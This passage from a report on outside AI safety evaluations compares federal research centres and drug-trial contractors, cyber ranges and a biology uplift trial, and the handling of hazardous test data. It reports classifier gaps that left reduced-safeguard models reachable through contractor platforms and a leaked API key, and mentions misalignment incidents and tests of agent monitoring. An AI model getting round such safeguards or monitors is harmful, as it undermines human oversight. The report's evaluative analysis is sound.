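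The agency and the centre sign a sponsoring agreement, which sets out the centre's purpose, how the two sides would end the arrangement, and whether the centre may work for anyone else. Energy Department laboratories use their operating contract as the sponsoring agreement, under a standard clause reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement*. An agreement can last up to five years, and the agency can renew it for up to five years at a time.

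The centre gets special access to government employees, facilities and data, including the proprietary data of the government's suppliers. In return it must disclose its affairs to the sponsoring agency, work objectively in the public interest, and have no organisational conflicts of interest, meaning other business that could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage. It cannot use its access to compete with private firms or bid against them for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC. It can work for other agencies if private firms cannot do the job.

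The ban on bidding does not cover the centre's parent organisation or the parent's other subsidiaries. A company can therefore run an FFRDC as a separate unit and still seek federal work through the rest of its business.

Before creating a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), an agency must check that no existing source can meet the need and, unless a law requires the centre, publish a notice at least 90 days ahead. It must also make sure that the government has enough expertise to evaluate the centre's work. The government therefore still needs to employ its own experts, much as OpenAI needs its own biosafety specialist to judge outside testers' reports.

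Before renewing an agreement, the agency reviews whether it still needs the work, whether someone else could do it, and how well the centre has controlled costs, kept its skills current and stayed independent. If the agency withdraws, another agency can take over the sponsorship. Otherwise the government has to phase the centre out.

### Cost, mission growth and oversight

Federally funded research centres are expensive. The 41 US centres spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025, $31.3 billion of it from the federal government, according to NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. That averages about $776 million per centre, though very large laboratories raise the average. The Center for Communications and Computing had a contract worth about $713 million over nearly ten years, or a little over $70 million a year.

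The government awarded that contract without competition and agreed to cover the centre's costs plus a fixed fee. Such terms suit research whose cost nobody can predict, but they give the centre little reason to keep costs down. The Congressional Research Service lists noncompetitive contracts among the standing concerns about FFRDCs, along with weak oversight, competition with private firms and mission creep. Mission creep is understandable, because giving a trusted centre an extra task takes an agency less effort than running a competition for it.

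A 2022 GAO review found that the Defense Department's central research office had no guaranteed access to annual performance data on the ten centres the department sponsors. Other parts of the department collected those data, and the office received only the fuller reviews they carried out at least once every five years. GAO recommended that the department fix the gap in access. A five-year wait for performance information would matter more in AI, where the model a centre was set up to study would be long obsolete by its first full review.

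These findings concern management and provide little evidence about whether the centres tell their sponsors things they don't want to hear. The sponsor itself conducts the renewal review, which has to consider the centre's independence. That is a reasonable way to find a centre that has become too close to a weapons manufacturer, but it is poorly suited to finding one that has learned to agree with the sponsor.

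### How a drug company transfers duties to a CRO

A drug company that tests a new medicine in people is the trial's sponsor. It has to choose qualified investigators (the doctors who run the trial), monitor their work and keep records. If it decides the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, it must stop the affected studies within five working days.

Under section 312.52 of the FDA's regulations, a sponsor can transfer any or all of these duties to a CRO, but must do so in writing. Unless the sponsor transfers all of them, the document must list each duty the CRO is taking on, and any duty not listed stays with the sponsor. For example, if the document says the CRO will select investigators and collect data but doesn't mention monitoring, the sponsor remains responsible for monitoring.

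The sponsor must also give the FDA the CRO's name and a list of the transferred duties, under a clause in FDA's *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 4*. A CRO that fails in one of those duties faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor would. The sponsor can transfer much of its responsibility this way, but someone must remain responsible for every duty.

The FDA can inspect and copy trial records. It can also bar an investigator who repeatedly or deliberately submits false information, and then re-examine the drug applications that used that person's data.

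Written duties can still be unclear. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sponsors and CROs both have key role in quality; FDA* (2011), FDA official Ann Meeker O'Connell attributed problems to vague transfers of duties and to sponsors that did too little to oversee contract research organisations (CROs). This is one official's experience and does not establish whether CROs run worse trials than sponsors do. A fair comparison would have to account for which trials sponsors hand over, because CROs that get most of the large multinational trials could have more errors even if they are just as careful.

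### The Industrial Bio-Test fraud

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), based near Chicago, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States in the 1970s. It ran about 22,000 toxicology studies for chemical and drug companies, more than a third of all tests done in private US laboratories. Government agencies used the results to decide which products were safe.

Monsanto, one of its biggest customers, hired it in 1969 to run two-year rat studies of PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals. A former laboratory assistant later testified that wild rats had got into the rooms and chewed the feet of the caged rats. Dead animals decomposed before anyone could examine their tissues, and staff replaced some with live ones without recording it. The assistant also testified that he had watched the head of the rat laboratory make up body weights for periods with no records.

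The head of IBT's rat laboratory came from Monsanto in 1970 and returned in 1972. Company papers that emerged in later lawsuits suggest that Monsanto also influenced the written conclusions. In 1975 a draft report described one PCB product as "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked IBT to write instead that it "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and IBT agreed.

The FDA began to uncover the fraud in 1976, when it noticed inconsistent data in one of IBT's studies and looked at others. In 1977 IBT's president told Monsanto that he guessed the problems in its long-term studies amounted to fraud. A federal grand jury indicted four men in 1981, including the former head of the rat laboratory. Monsanto maintained that he was innocent. In October 1983 a federal judge convicted three of the laboratory's former officials of mail fraud and of lying to the government, according to an Environmental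 Protection Agency press release (EPA, 1983). The agency had approved some pesticides using IBT's data, and many of them needed lengthy retesting.

The fraud depended on incentives and weak oversight as well as a careless contractor. IBT's clients wanted reassuring results, key staff moved between the laboratory and a client, and regulators normally saw finished reports. A second laboratory hired by the same client on the same terms might have had the same incentives. The government found the problem by examining the underlying data.

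### A named director and a separate quality unit

The FDA issued its good laboratory practice rules in December 1978, and they took effect in June 1979. The agency's *PART I*, a background page on its laboratory inspections, attributes the rules to inspections in the 1970s that found unreliable safety studies. The EPA proposed its own version after learning of the allegations against IBT and adopted it in 1983.

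As defined in the eCFR, good laboratory practice applies to laboratory and animal studies that support an application to the FDA. Trials in people have separate rules, so a contract research organisation (CRO) that does both kinds of work has to follow both sets.

Each laboratory study must have a study director, a qualified scientist with overall responsibility for how staff conduct, interpret and report it. The regulation, quoted in FDA's *Organization & Personnel*, calls this person "the single point of study control". The director makes sure staff follow the approved protocol, record data accurately, document anything unexpected and archive the raw data when the study ends.

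The laboratory must also have a quality assurance unit. For each study, its members must be entirely separate from the people directing or doing the work. They inspect the study as it proceeds, report serious problems to the director and management immediately, and check for unauthorised departures from the protocol. At the end, they compare the final report with the raw data and sign a statement giving the dates of their inspections.

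The quality unit still works for the laboratory, so it is less independent than an outside auditor. But the people who check a study have not spent months working on it and do not have to defend their own decisions. FDA inspectors can also examine how the unit works.

These rules would have made IBT's fraud harder, because someone would have had to compare the reported weights with the original records, but they have not ended fraud. In a submission to Europe's food-safety authority, the scientists' network ENSSER cites a later case at Craven Labs in the 1990s and argues that good laboratory practice guarantees neither scientific quality nor freedom from the client's influence. ENSSER objects to companies paying for their own safety tests at all, but its narrower point about quality is hard to dispute, because a laboratory can perfectly follow a badly designed protocol.

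Government inspections can also miss fraud. Able Laboratories, a drug maker, passed several FDA inspections before inspectors found large-scale data falsification in 2005, as Chromatography Online (2025) reported. Able was not a CRO, so the case is evidence about inspections rather than outsourcing.

### How closely AI assessment resembles either model

AI assessment uses parts of both arrangements without the legal framework that governs them. A developer may give an outsider privileged access, as a government agency does with an FFRDC, and also pay for the work, as a drug company does with a CRO.

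| Feature | FFRDC | CRO | AI assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main user of the findings | Sponsoring agency | Drug company, then the FDA | Developer, for its release decision |
| Source of money | Almost entirely federal | Drug company | Developer, government or the evaluator's donors |
| Division of duties | Sponsoring agreement defines the mission | Written list; everything else stays with the sponsor | Whatever the parties agree privately |
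| Access to confidential data | Government's and suppliers' data | Data from the study | Whatever the developer allows |
| Conflicts of interest | Centre must have none and cannot compete for most federal contracts | CRO can serve rival companies; investigators disclose financial interests | Each organisation sets its own policy |
| Duration | Up to five years, renewable | Length of the study | Often days or weeks for each model |
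| Test plan | Fits the centre's mission; the sponsor chooses the work | Written protocol before the study | Often changes between models |
| Compulsory outside check | Agency review before renewal | FDA inspection of records | Usually none |

The largest difference is that US AI developers decide for themselves whether a model is ready for release, while a drug company can't sell a new medicine until the FDA has accepted the evidence. The FDA can therefore demand records and reject a study it does not trust. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, has no comparable veto.

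AI assessment also has no single sponsoring agency. CAISI leads unclassified testing, while the NNSA holds the nuclear secrets. FFRDC rules allow several agencies to sponsor one centre if one takes the lead, so the obstacle is mainly political. The agencies would have to agree on who sets priorities and who can see classified results.

Good laboratory practice requires each study to have an approved protocol and a record of any changes, but it does not require every laboratory to run the same experiment. An AI developer could therefore meet these requirements even while the field disagrees about which tests are best. Open-ended red teaming is harder to plan, but testers can still agree beforehand on which model version they will use, what they will record and how they will score it.

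Speed is a more serious problem. IBT's rat studies were supposed to last two years, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days after giving SecureBio access to it. If an agency had announced a new FFRDC on the day SecureBio got access, it could not have signed the contract until about two months after the release. A centre could assess a model before launch only if it already had staff, computers and access agreements.

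AI models can also change during an assessment. A laboratory must establish the identity, purity and stability of the substance it tests, but AI testers often work on an early version that differs from the public release, as the red teamers did with Claude Mythos 5.1. For certain studies of how the body absorbs a drug, drug rules require the sponsor to keep samples of what it tested and give them to the FDA on request. As a partial remedy, AI developers could similarly keep each version that outside testers used, so that someone else could repeat a disputed test.

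### An FFRDC for AI assessment

The Los Alamos researchers who studied novices in a laboratory suggested something like an FFRDC, a consortium that would run a few large uplift studies for everyone. A permanent centre could run these studies and keep biologists, chemists and security researchers on staff between model releases. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, could sponsor the centre jointly with the Energy Department.

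Strict conflict-of-interest rules would be an FFRDC's main attraction for developers. A company may hesitate to show its unreleased model to a firm that also works for its competitors or wants to sell AI products. An FFRDC could promise not to do either commercially, and its funding would not depend on winning the next contract from a developer. It could also build up knowledge over several generations of models, which is hard to do in a series of one-week engagements.

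The acquisition rules bind a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) and its sponsor, but give the government no new right to a private company's model. An FFRDC gets a supplier's data because the supplier already does business with the government. To get access to an AI model that the government has not bought, an FFRDC would need the developer's permission or a separate law. Without such a law, a developer could cut off access after a critical report.

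The government might also struggle to justify a new centre, because it would first have to conclude that existing organisations such as SecureBio, METR and commercial security firms could not do the work effectively. That conclusion seems plausible for classified nuclear questions and large laboratory studies. It is less plausible for running a standard set of biology questions on each new model, which is close to the routine testing that the 1967 criteria excluded.

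Existing national laboratories could take on some of the harder work without the 90-day notice, if it fits their missions. This would be faster and would avoid building new laboratories. But they already have large programmes, and a director with a limited number of cleared weapons specialists may need them for more urgent work than meeting a developer's release schedule.

Government funding would also expose the centre to politics. After the dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic in February 2026, the Energy Department put its contracts with the company under review. An FFRDC under the same department might have had to stop work on Claude, whatever its scientists thought. Joint sponsorship by several agencies would help if one withdrew, but not if the president ordered them all to withdraw. Governments that want a more dependable centre could legally require it to assess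 every developer's models on the same terms.

### Drug-testing rules for AI developers

The CRO model would be easier to adopt because developers could start without setting up a new institution. For each assessment, a developer could publish a list of duties like the one a drug sponsor gives the FDA. The list would name who wrote the threat model, built the tests, chose the model version, graded the answers and judged the overall risk. Any duty not on the list would stay with the developer.

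This would clear up a common ambiguity in system cards, where a reader may see the names of several respected organisations and assume they endorsed the conclusion. Outsiders graded or interpreted several of the tests on Mythos 5.1, but the system card names none who judged whether the model had reached CB-2. Under the drug rule's default, that judgment would clearly be Anthropic's alone.

Developers could also appoint a study director for each major test and a separate quality reviewer. The reviewer would compare the planned settings with the actual ones, check that the report included every run, and trace its figures back to the transcripts. This review might have caught the web-search error that led OpenAI to correct a biology score for GPT-6 Astra. A protocol written before testing could also specify which results would cross a threshold, as critics wanted Anthropic to do for Mythos 5.2.

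These checks would add time and paperwork to assessments that are already rushed. Software could do much of the comparison between settings, transcripts and reported scores, but someone would still have to investigate discrepancies. A small nonprofit might not be able to afford a full quality unit, but could share one with other evaluators. Developers could also reserve the full procedure for tests used to decide whether a model stays below a threshold.

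The list of duties would have little effect unless someone could enforce it. A CRO has reason to take its duties seriously because the FDA can act against it directly, whereas an AI evaluator that did careless work would mostly risk its reputation and future contracts. Legal liability would give evaluators a stronger incentive, but it might drive away small specialist groups, particularly if they had only a few days with a model and no control over what the developer showed them. It would be fairer to make evaluators liable for false records and for duties they had accepted in writing, and to leave the developer responsible for a decision based on too little access.

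Record-keeping would also do little to show whether the hardest judgments were sound. A quality reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had accurately reported its expert panel's scores for Mythos 5.1, but would need to be a biologist or chemist to tell whether the experts had asked the right questions.

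## Why are cyber and biological assessments staffed differently?

A computer can usually detect whether a model has broken into a test network, and the tester can repeat the test the same day. It takes longer to find out whether a model's advice would help a beginner grow a virus. This is a large part of why developers can do much of their cyber testing with their own engineers but need outside laboratories and expert panels for biology. Two tests published in 2026 show how much work each kind of evidence takes.

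### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In one range, "The Last Ones", an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 completed steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A machine records the steps, so even a failed attempt shows how far the model got, and no expert has to grade it.

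AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this checkpoint finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, more than a third of the time if the two checkpoints were equally good. But the newer checkpoint also finished a second range that no model had finished before. AISI could reduce the remaining doubt by running more attempts.

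These ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise models for setting off alarms, so AISI built a harder one, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It has endpoint protection and other defences, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. A model succeeds if it recovers one administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

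Building the range took five months, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The slow and expensive part of a cyber test is therefore building one that is hard enough, and it may not stay hard for long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already scored almost perfectly on the longest tasks in AISI's older set of hacking problems.

People also have to interpret the result. AISI found that a mistake in the range's router gave the models a better starting position than intended, which no one could have seen from the success rate alone. The range also had no human defenders. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the range's design, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

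### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

In biology, a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, found no significant gain for beginners who used AI models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* as the largest public randomised trial of its kind. The earlier laboratory trials by Anthropic and Los Alamos had only eight and ten participants, respectively.

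From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. These tasks resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers chose safe materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected.

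The trial needed far more people and space than a cyber range:

| What the trial needed | Details |
|---|---|
| Participants' time | 39 sessions of four hours, with hourly pay; average attendance was 37 sessions |
| Premises | An equipped laboratory at biosafety level 2, with separate spaces for the two groups |
| People running it | Ten of the 12 authors worked at Active Site; two coordinators carried samples so that the scorers did not know who had used AI |
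| Outside checks | An ethics board, a biosafety committee, an independent statistician and a three-person committee on attendance |
| Advice | A ten-member board, and help from staff at six AI developers |

Based on average attendance, participants spent a combined total of about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI making beginners about a quarter less likely to succeed to making them more than twice as likely.

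Even this large trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core sequence, but at the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. By a standard sample-size calculation, a 90% chance would require more than 400 people in each group, nearly six times as many participants. Developers can pay for another dozen runs when a cyber result is doubtful, but few could afford to repeat this trial at that size.

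The trial also took too long to inform most release decisions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while it was running, so participants had access to them only for the last weeks or days. The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the final session, and cited documents on Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which participants had not used.

Researchers can learn more from a slow trial by keeping its transcripts. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations. The 2025 models had frequently given wrong advice, and 2026 models gave more accurate advice. This kind of analysis is a much cheaper way to assess new models than another eight-week laboratory trial, but it cannot show whether beginners would follow the better advice successfully.

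### Why the work needs different people

The two cases differ on most of the features that determine who should do the work.

| Feature | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Can a machine check success? | Usually | For knowledge questions and laboratory samples, but rarely for plans |
| How long does a test take? | Hours to a few days | Hours for questions; weeks or months in a laboratory |
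| Is a realistic test lawful and safe? | Yes, on an isolated copy of a network | No, so testers use harmless stand-ins |
| How many experts are there? | A large commercial market, with fewer top specialists | Many biologists, but few who also know weapons and AI models |
| Do their skills overlap with software engineering? | Heavily | Mostly not, except in computational biology |
| How much threat knowledge is secret? | Some, especially about attackers and unreported flaws | Some, especially about what hostile groups are planning |

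Biological assessments can also use instruments to check success, as Active Site did with cell counters, DNA sequencing and other laboratory measurements. But these measurements require someone to do the laboratory work first. If developers test written plans instead, they avoid that work but need experts to judge the plans.

Developers can also use computer-based tasks to test how much AI models help beginners with biology, but the results can be misleading. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts the Active Site laboratory trial with a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, in which beginners with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two studies measured different things, so the gap between their results is only a rough guide to how much harder laboratory work is. Still, a developer that ran only the computer-based study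 could easily overestimate how much AI models would help a beginner in a laboratory.

The user's skill also matters. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners with AI models scored 28%, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The models may have differed, but the beginners probably didn't get all they could from theirs. An uplift study therefore needs real participants rather than a machine-learning engineer running the model alone.

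Realistic cyber tests are easier to arrange lawfully because a company can attack a network it owns, although some tests have accidentally reached real systems. Nobody can responsibly test whether a model helps make a dangerous virus by asking volunteers to make one. Biologists have to choose a safe task that is difficult for the same reasons, and they disagree about what those reasons are. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers weak protection. The Active Site trial partly supports this view. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be much harder, but very few people completed the whole sequence.

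These differences favour in-house engineers for cyber tests. Once a range exists, most of the work is software engineering, such as connecting the model to tools, running many attempts and finding out why some failed. AISI built Inspect Cyber to help researchers create variants of a test and check that it can be solved. Employees can also test each checkpoint as it appears. A new checkpoint of an existing model can matter, as it did with Mythos Preview.

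The cyber range itself is a better thing to buy. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that AISI moved from adapting public hacking puzzles to designing its own ranges because the puzzles were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly. Few AI engineers have designed a realistic corporate network with several layers of defence. A specialist firm can also spread the cost over several customers if it keeps the range's solution out of models' training data.

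Biological assessments suit a small in-house team that can maintain the threat model, choose stand-ins and judge whether a result matters for the developer's own model. The developer does not need its own trial laboratory, which would be idle for much of the year and used mostly to study questions that other developers share. It also cannot employ a specialist in every relevant organism and technique, so it has to assemble panels for particular questions.

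### The two labour markets

Security specialists can legally practise attacking networks because banks, retailers and government departments hire them to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises hosted ranges for AI companies and governments, designed by people who carry out such attacks for clients. These specialists can keep their skills current and earn a living between AI contracts, so a developer doesn't have to employ them all year to keep them available.

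A developer can also train some of its existing staff, and OpenAI does not require security knowledge even for its cybersecurity researcher role. But top security specialists are still hard to find. As models improve, the tests need people who can recognise an original attack or a subtle flaw in a cyber range, and many other employers want those people.

Biology has a large workforce too, but most biologists have never worked on dangerous viruses, and few of those who have also know how to question a language model. Specialists' skills also tend to be narrow, so a plant virologist may be little help on a human pathogen, and someone who knows a virus well may know nothing about how a hostile group would acquire equipment. Hiring ten specialists with different expertise for a week each can therefore be more useful than employing one for a year.

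The names on the Active Site paper suggest how small the specialised community is. Jasper Götting, the Virology Capabilities Test's lead author, sat on the trial's three-person attendance committee. So did Lennart Justen, whose work on biology benchmarks helped the researchers choose the models. Both also commented on Epoch AI's 2025 review of developers' biological tests. It is reasonable to consult people who know the subject, but a developer that consults three organisations may hear from the same few people, or from people who trained together.

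Developers also recruit from this pool. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, who led the study of computer-based biology tasks while at the data company Scale AI, moved to OpenAI in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Each hire strengthens a developer's internal team but leaves fewer outsiders to check its work. The effect is probably smaller in cybersecurity, because many specialists work for companies with no connection to AI.

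### How well 2026 practice fits

AISI's work closely fits the cyber pattern, although AISI is a government body. Its staff run the tests and analyse the results, while SpecterOps helps build the cyber ranges. Developers depart from the pattern when they want a second opinion and pay an outside firm to do the whole assessment.

OpenAI has used Irregular in this way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection, and concludes that the abilities observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI later reported that the same model had broken into Zero Energy in every completed run. The two organisations used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened", so both could be right. A developer that bought only one of these tests would have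 had an incomplete picture, which is a good reason to use ranges from more than one builder.

Cyber assessment also needs more human labour than one might expect from its machine-recorded scores. To compare models with people, AISI timed human experts on over a third of its older hacking tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks. As models take on attacks that would take a person days or weeks, these comparisons will cost more, and developers may have to share them as they share laboratory trials.

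In biology, the Active Site trial fits the pattern. The Frontier Model Forum was one of three funders, so its member companies could share the cost and use the same results. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab could work similarly for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google DeepMind also plans to work closely with it. Reflection, which developed the Beam model, started with a cheaper study that gave participants five hours to write a plan and involved no laboratory work. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, laboratory trials for the company's more capable models are at an early stage.

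Much routine biological testing, however, looks more like cyber work. Ho and Berg (2025) found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that automatically graded questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Once biologists have written these questions, in-house engineers can run them on every checkpoint. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* has since introduced a benchmark of 100 tasks on interpreting raw data from routine experiments. The benchmark measures useful scientific ability, but the same skill could help someone whose dangerous experiment had failed.

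Engineers will likely be able to test a larger share of biology. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents can now choose and operate some specialised biological software, a task that used to require knowledge of both biology and computing. It recommends that developers test whether agents can run such tools through several steps or rebuild restricted ones from published papers. An engineer can set up most of a test like this and check whether the software ran, but a biologist still has to judge whether its output would be dangerous.

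Robots may also make some laboratory tests faster. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, and that together they ran more than 36,000 protein-production experiments in six months. People chose the goal and set the limits, and GPT-5 worked out the details of the experiments. Researchers could use similar laboratories to test whether a model can improve an experiment over several rounds, but they would learn little about whether it can teach a beginner to do the work by hand. OpenAI also still needed an outside company's laboratory.

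### Chemical and nuclear work

Chemical assessment is staffed more like biological assessment than cyber assessment. Testers can't safely make a weapon to check a model's advice, so someone with practical experience has to judge whether a written plan would work. The panels can be even smaller than in biology, as with the three chemists for Mythos 5.1. A developer needs at least one chemist, on staff or on a long contract, who can recognise a serious result, but it will usually have to find the rest of the panel outside.

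For nuclear weapons, secrecy affects staffing more than the speed of the test or the supply of graduates does. A physicist hired by a developer would need a clearance to compare the model's answers with classified designs, and could not freely tell colleagues the results. A developer therefore has to rely on a government partner, as Anthropic did with the National Nuclear Security Administration.

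## How are hazardous information and reduced-safeguard models controlled outside the developer?

A developer that brings in outside testers can lose control of hazardous information, a reduced-safeguard model, or an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task). Hazardous information includes test questions about a pathogen, correct answers, and an expert's notes on where a model's plan went wrong. Someone with access to a reduced-safeguard model could use it for purposes other than the test. An agent could act outside its test environment and harm people who never agreed to take part.

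A developer cannot recall information once someone has read it, but it can usually cut off access to a model, because most outside testers use the model through the developer's servers and have no copy of their own. An agent can do damage within minutes, so people have to contain it before the test starts.

### Questions, answers and findings

Testers can avoid many information hazards by using harmless stand-ins. Active Site could publish the results of its laboratory trial because the tasks gave readers no way to make a weapon. But nobody can directly check how well a stand-in represents the real danger.

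If a test needs hazardous material, the developer can divide the work on a need-to-know basis. One expert might grade a plan's laboratory steps and another its equipment purchases, with neither seeing the whole plan. Both graders could miss a flaw that appears only when the parts are combined, so at least one trusted person still has to read everything.

Evaluators also limit what their own staff can see. After testing Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents for weaknesses, METR (2026) gave the company a 26-page report and showed a redacted version to only some METR employees. It published more detailed findings in May. Colleagues are often the first to catch a researcher's mistakes, but until then those at METR had only the redacted version or no report at all.

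Secure rooms and isolated computers make copying harder. Other scientists cannot repeat work done this way, such as the pandemic specialists' tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. The experts doing it may also have to work without the software and colleagues they normally rely on.

Deleting transcripts after a test removes a hazard but destroys evidence. SecureBio and RAND could not have studied why AI models had not helped Active Site's beginners more if nobody had kept the conversations. If Anthropic switches off its own storage for an outside test, the tester may have the only record. A sensible contract would require the tester to keep that record, encrypted, for a fixed period.

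Redaction lets a developer publish a report without its most sensitive parts. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it redacted text that might directly help someone misuse a model or might reveal commercial information without enough public benefit. METR saw all the redacted text, and Anthropic asked it whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2026) also received the unredacted version of a later report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and discussed the redactions in its published review. This is an easy way to reassure readers, although they still have to trust the reviewer about what is missing.

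Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft section of its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web, the review included the criticism that Anthropic had fully redacted an important incident when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair. A company's own model is a poor substitute for an outside reviewer, but the suggestion is good because a short description of the type of failure would often let readers judge an incident's importance without exposing the details.

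Secrecy law restricts who may read findings about nuclear weapons, so the National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of warning signs instead of the findings. The law protects the information better than a contract does, but it allows the least scrutiny, because outside scientists cannot check the evidence.

### Who can use a reduced-safeguard model

Developers control access to reduced-safeguard models mainly through vetting and logging. In vetting, the developer checks a tester's identity, employer and reason for access, then approves that person for a limited time. This tends to favour people the developer already knows, which further narrows a small panel of experts. Logging lets the developer see whether a tester has strayed from the agreed work. It also reveals the tester's methods, so the developer could prepare the next model for the same questions.

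Besides testers, outside contractors also use models with reduced safeguards. They hold conversations with a model and rate its answers, and developers use this feedback to train models. Anthropic's biological filters did not run for eleven months on the platforms it used for this work.

Anthropic first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025. From then until April 2026, The Next Web reported, the classifiers covered none of the traffic through the human-feedback platforms. Anthropic disclosed this gap in the August risk report. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

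The cause was a software flag meant for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the recording of suspicious traffic. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards plan had listed real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls as separate protections, but on these platforms the flag disabled the classifiers and left offline monitoring with nothing to review.

Access controls were the remaining safeguard, and Anthropic had relied on outside vendors to vet contractors. Many vendors' screening could not have stopped even someone seeking help with a known weapon, the less demanding of the two biological threats Anthropic considers. The company acknowledged that before April 2026 a hostile person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have given them enough access.

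### What Anthropic's review found

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors had typed, with instructions to flag harmful biology. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts.

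They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

The sample of red-teaming transcripts is the weakest part of this review. Finding nothing concerning in 30 of the 378 transcripts is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with up to about 34 concerning transcripts in the full set. An attacker hired as a red teamer would have had the best excuse for asking about weapons, so Anthropic had the most reason to read all of these transcripts. The review also depended on Sonnet 5, because staff would have been unlikely to see a dangerous conversation that the model failed to flag.

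In August, Anthropic raised its February rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from very low to low. The original rating had not considered the human-feedback platforms. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) called the revision a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Anthropic separately raised its current rating for misalignment, the danger that a model acts on harmful aims of its own, from very low to low after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

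The change to the biological rating seems right even though nobody found an attack. A developer that has overlooked one route around its filters for eleven months has reason to suspect others, as Anthropic said. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed that this was the main worry. He added that if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, there was a good chance they had gone around them without having to defeat them.

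In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few people at data-labelling vendors had obtained an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview. The access route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for about two weeks with no biological classifiers blocking requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and found no theft of model weights or customer data.

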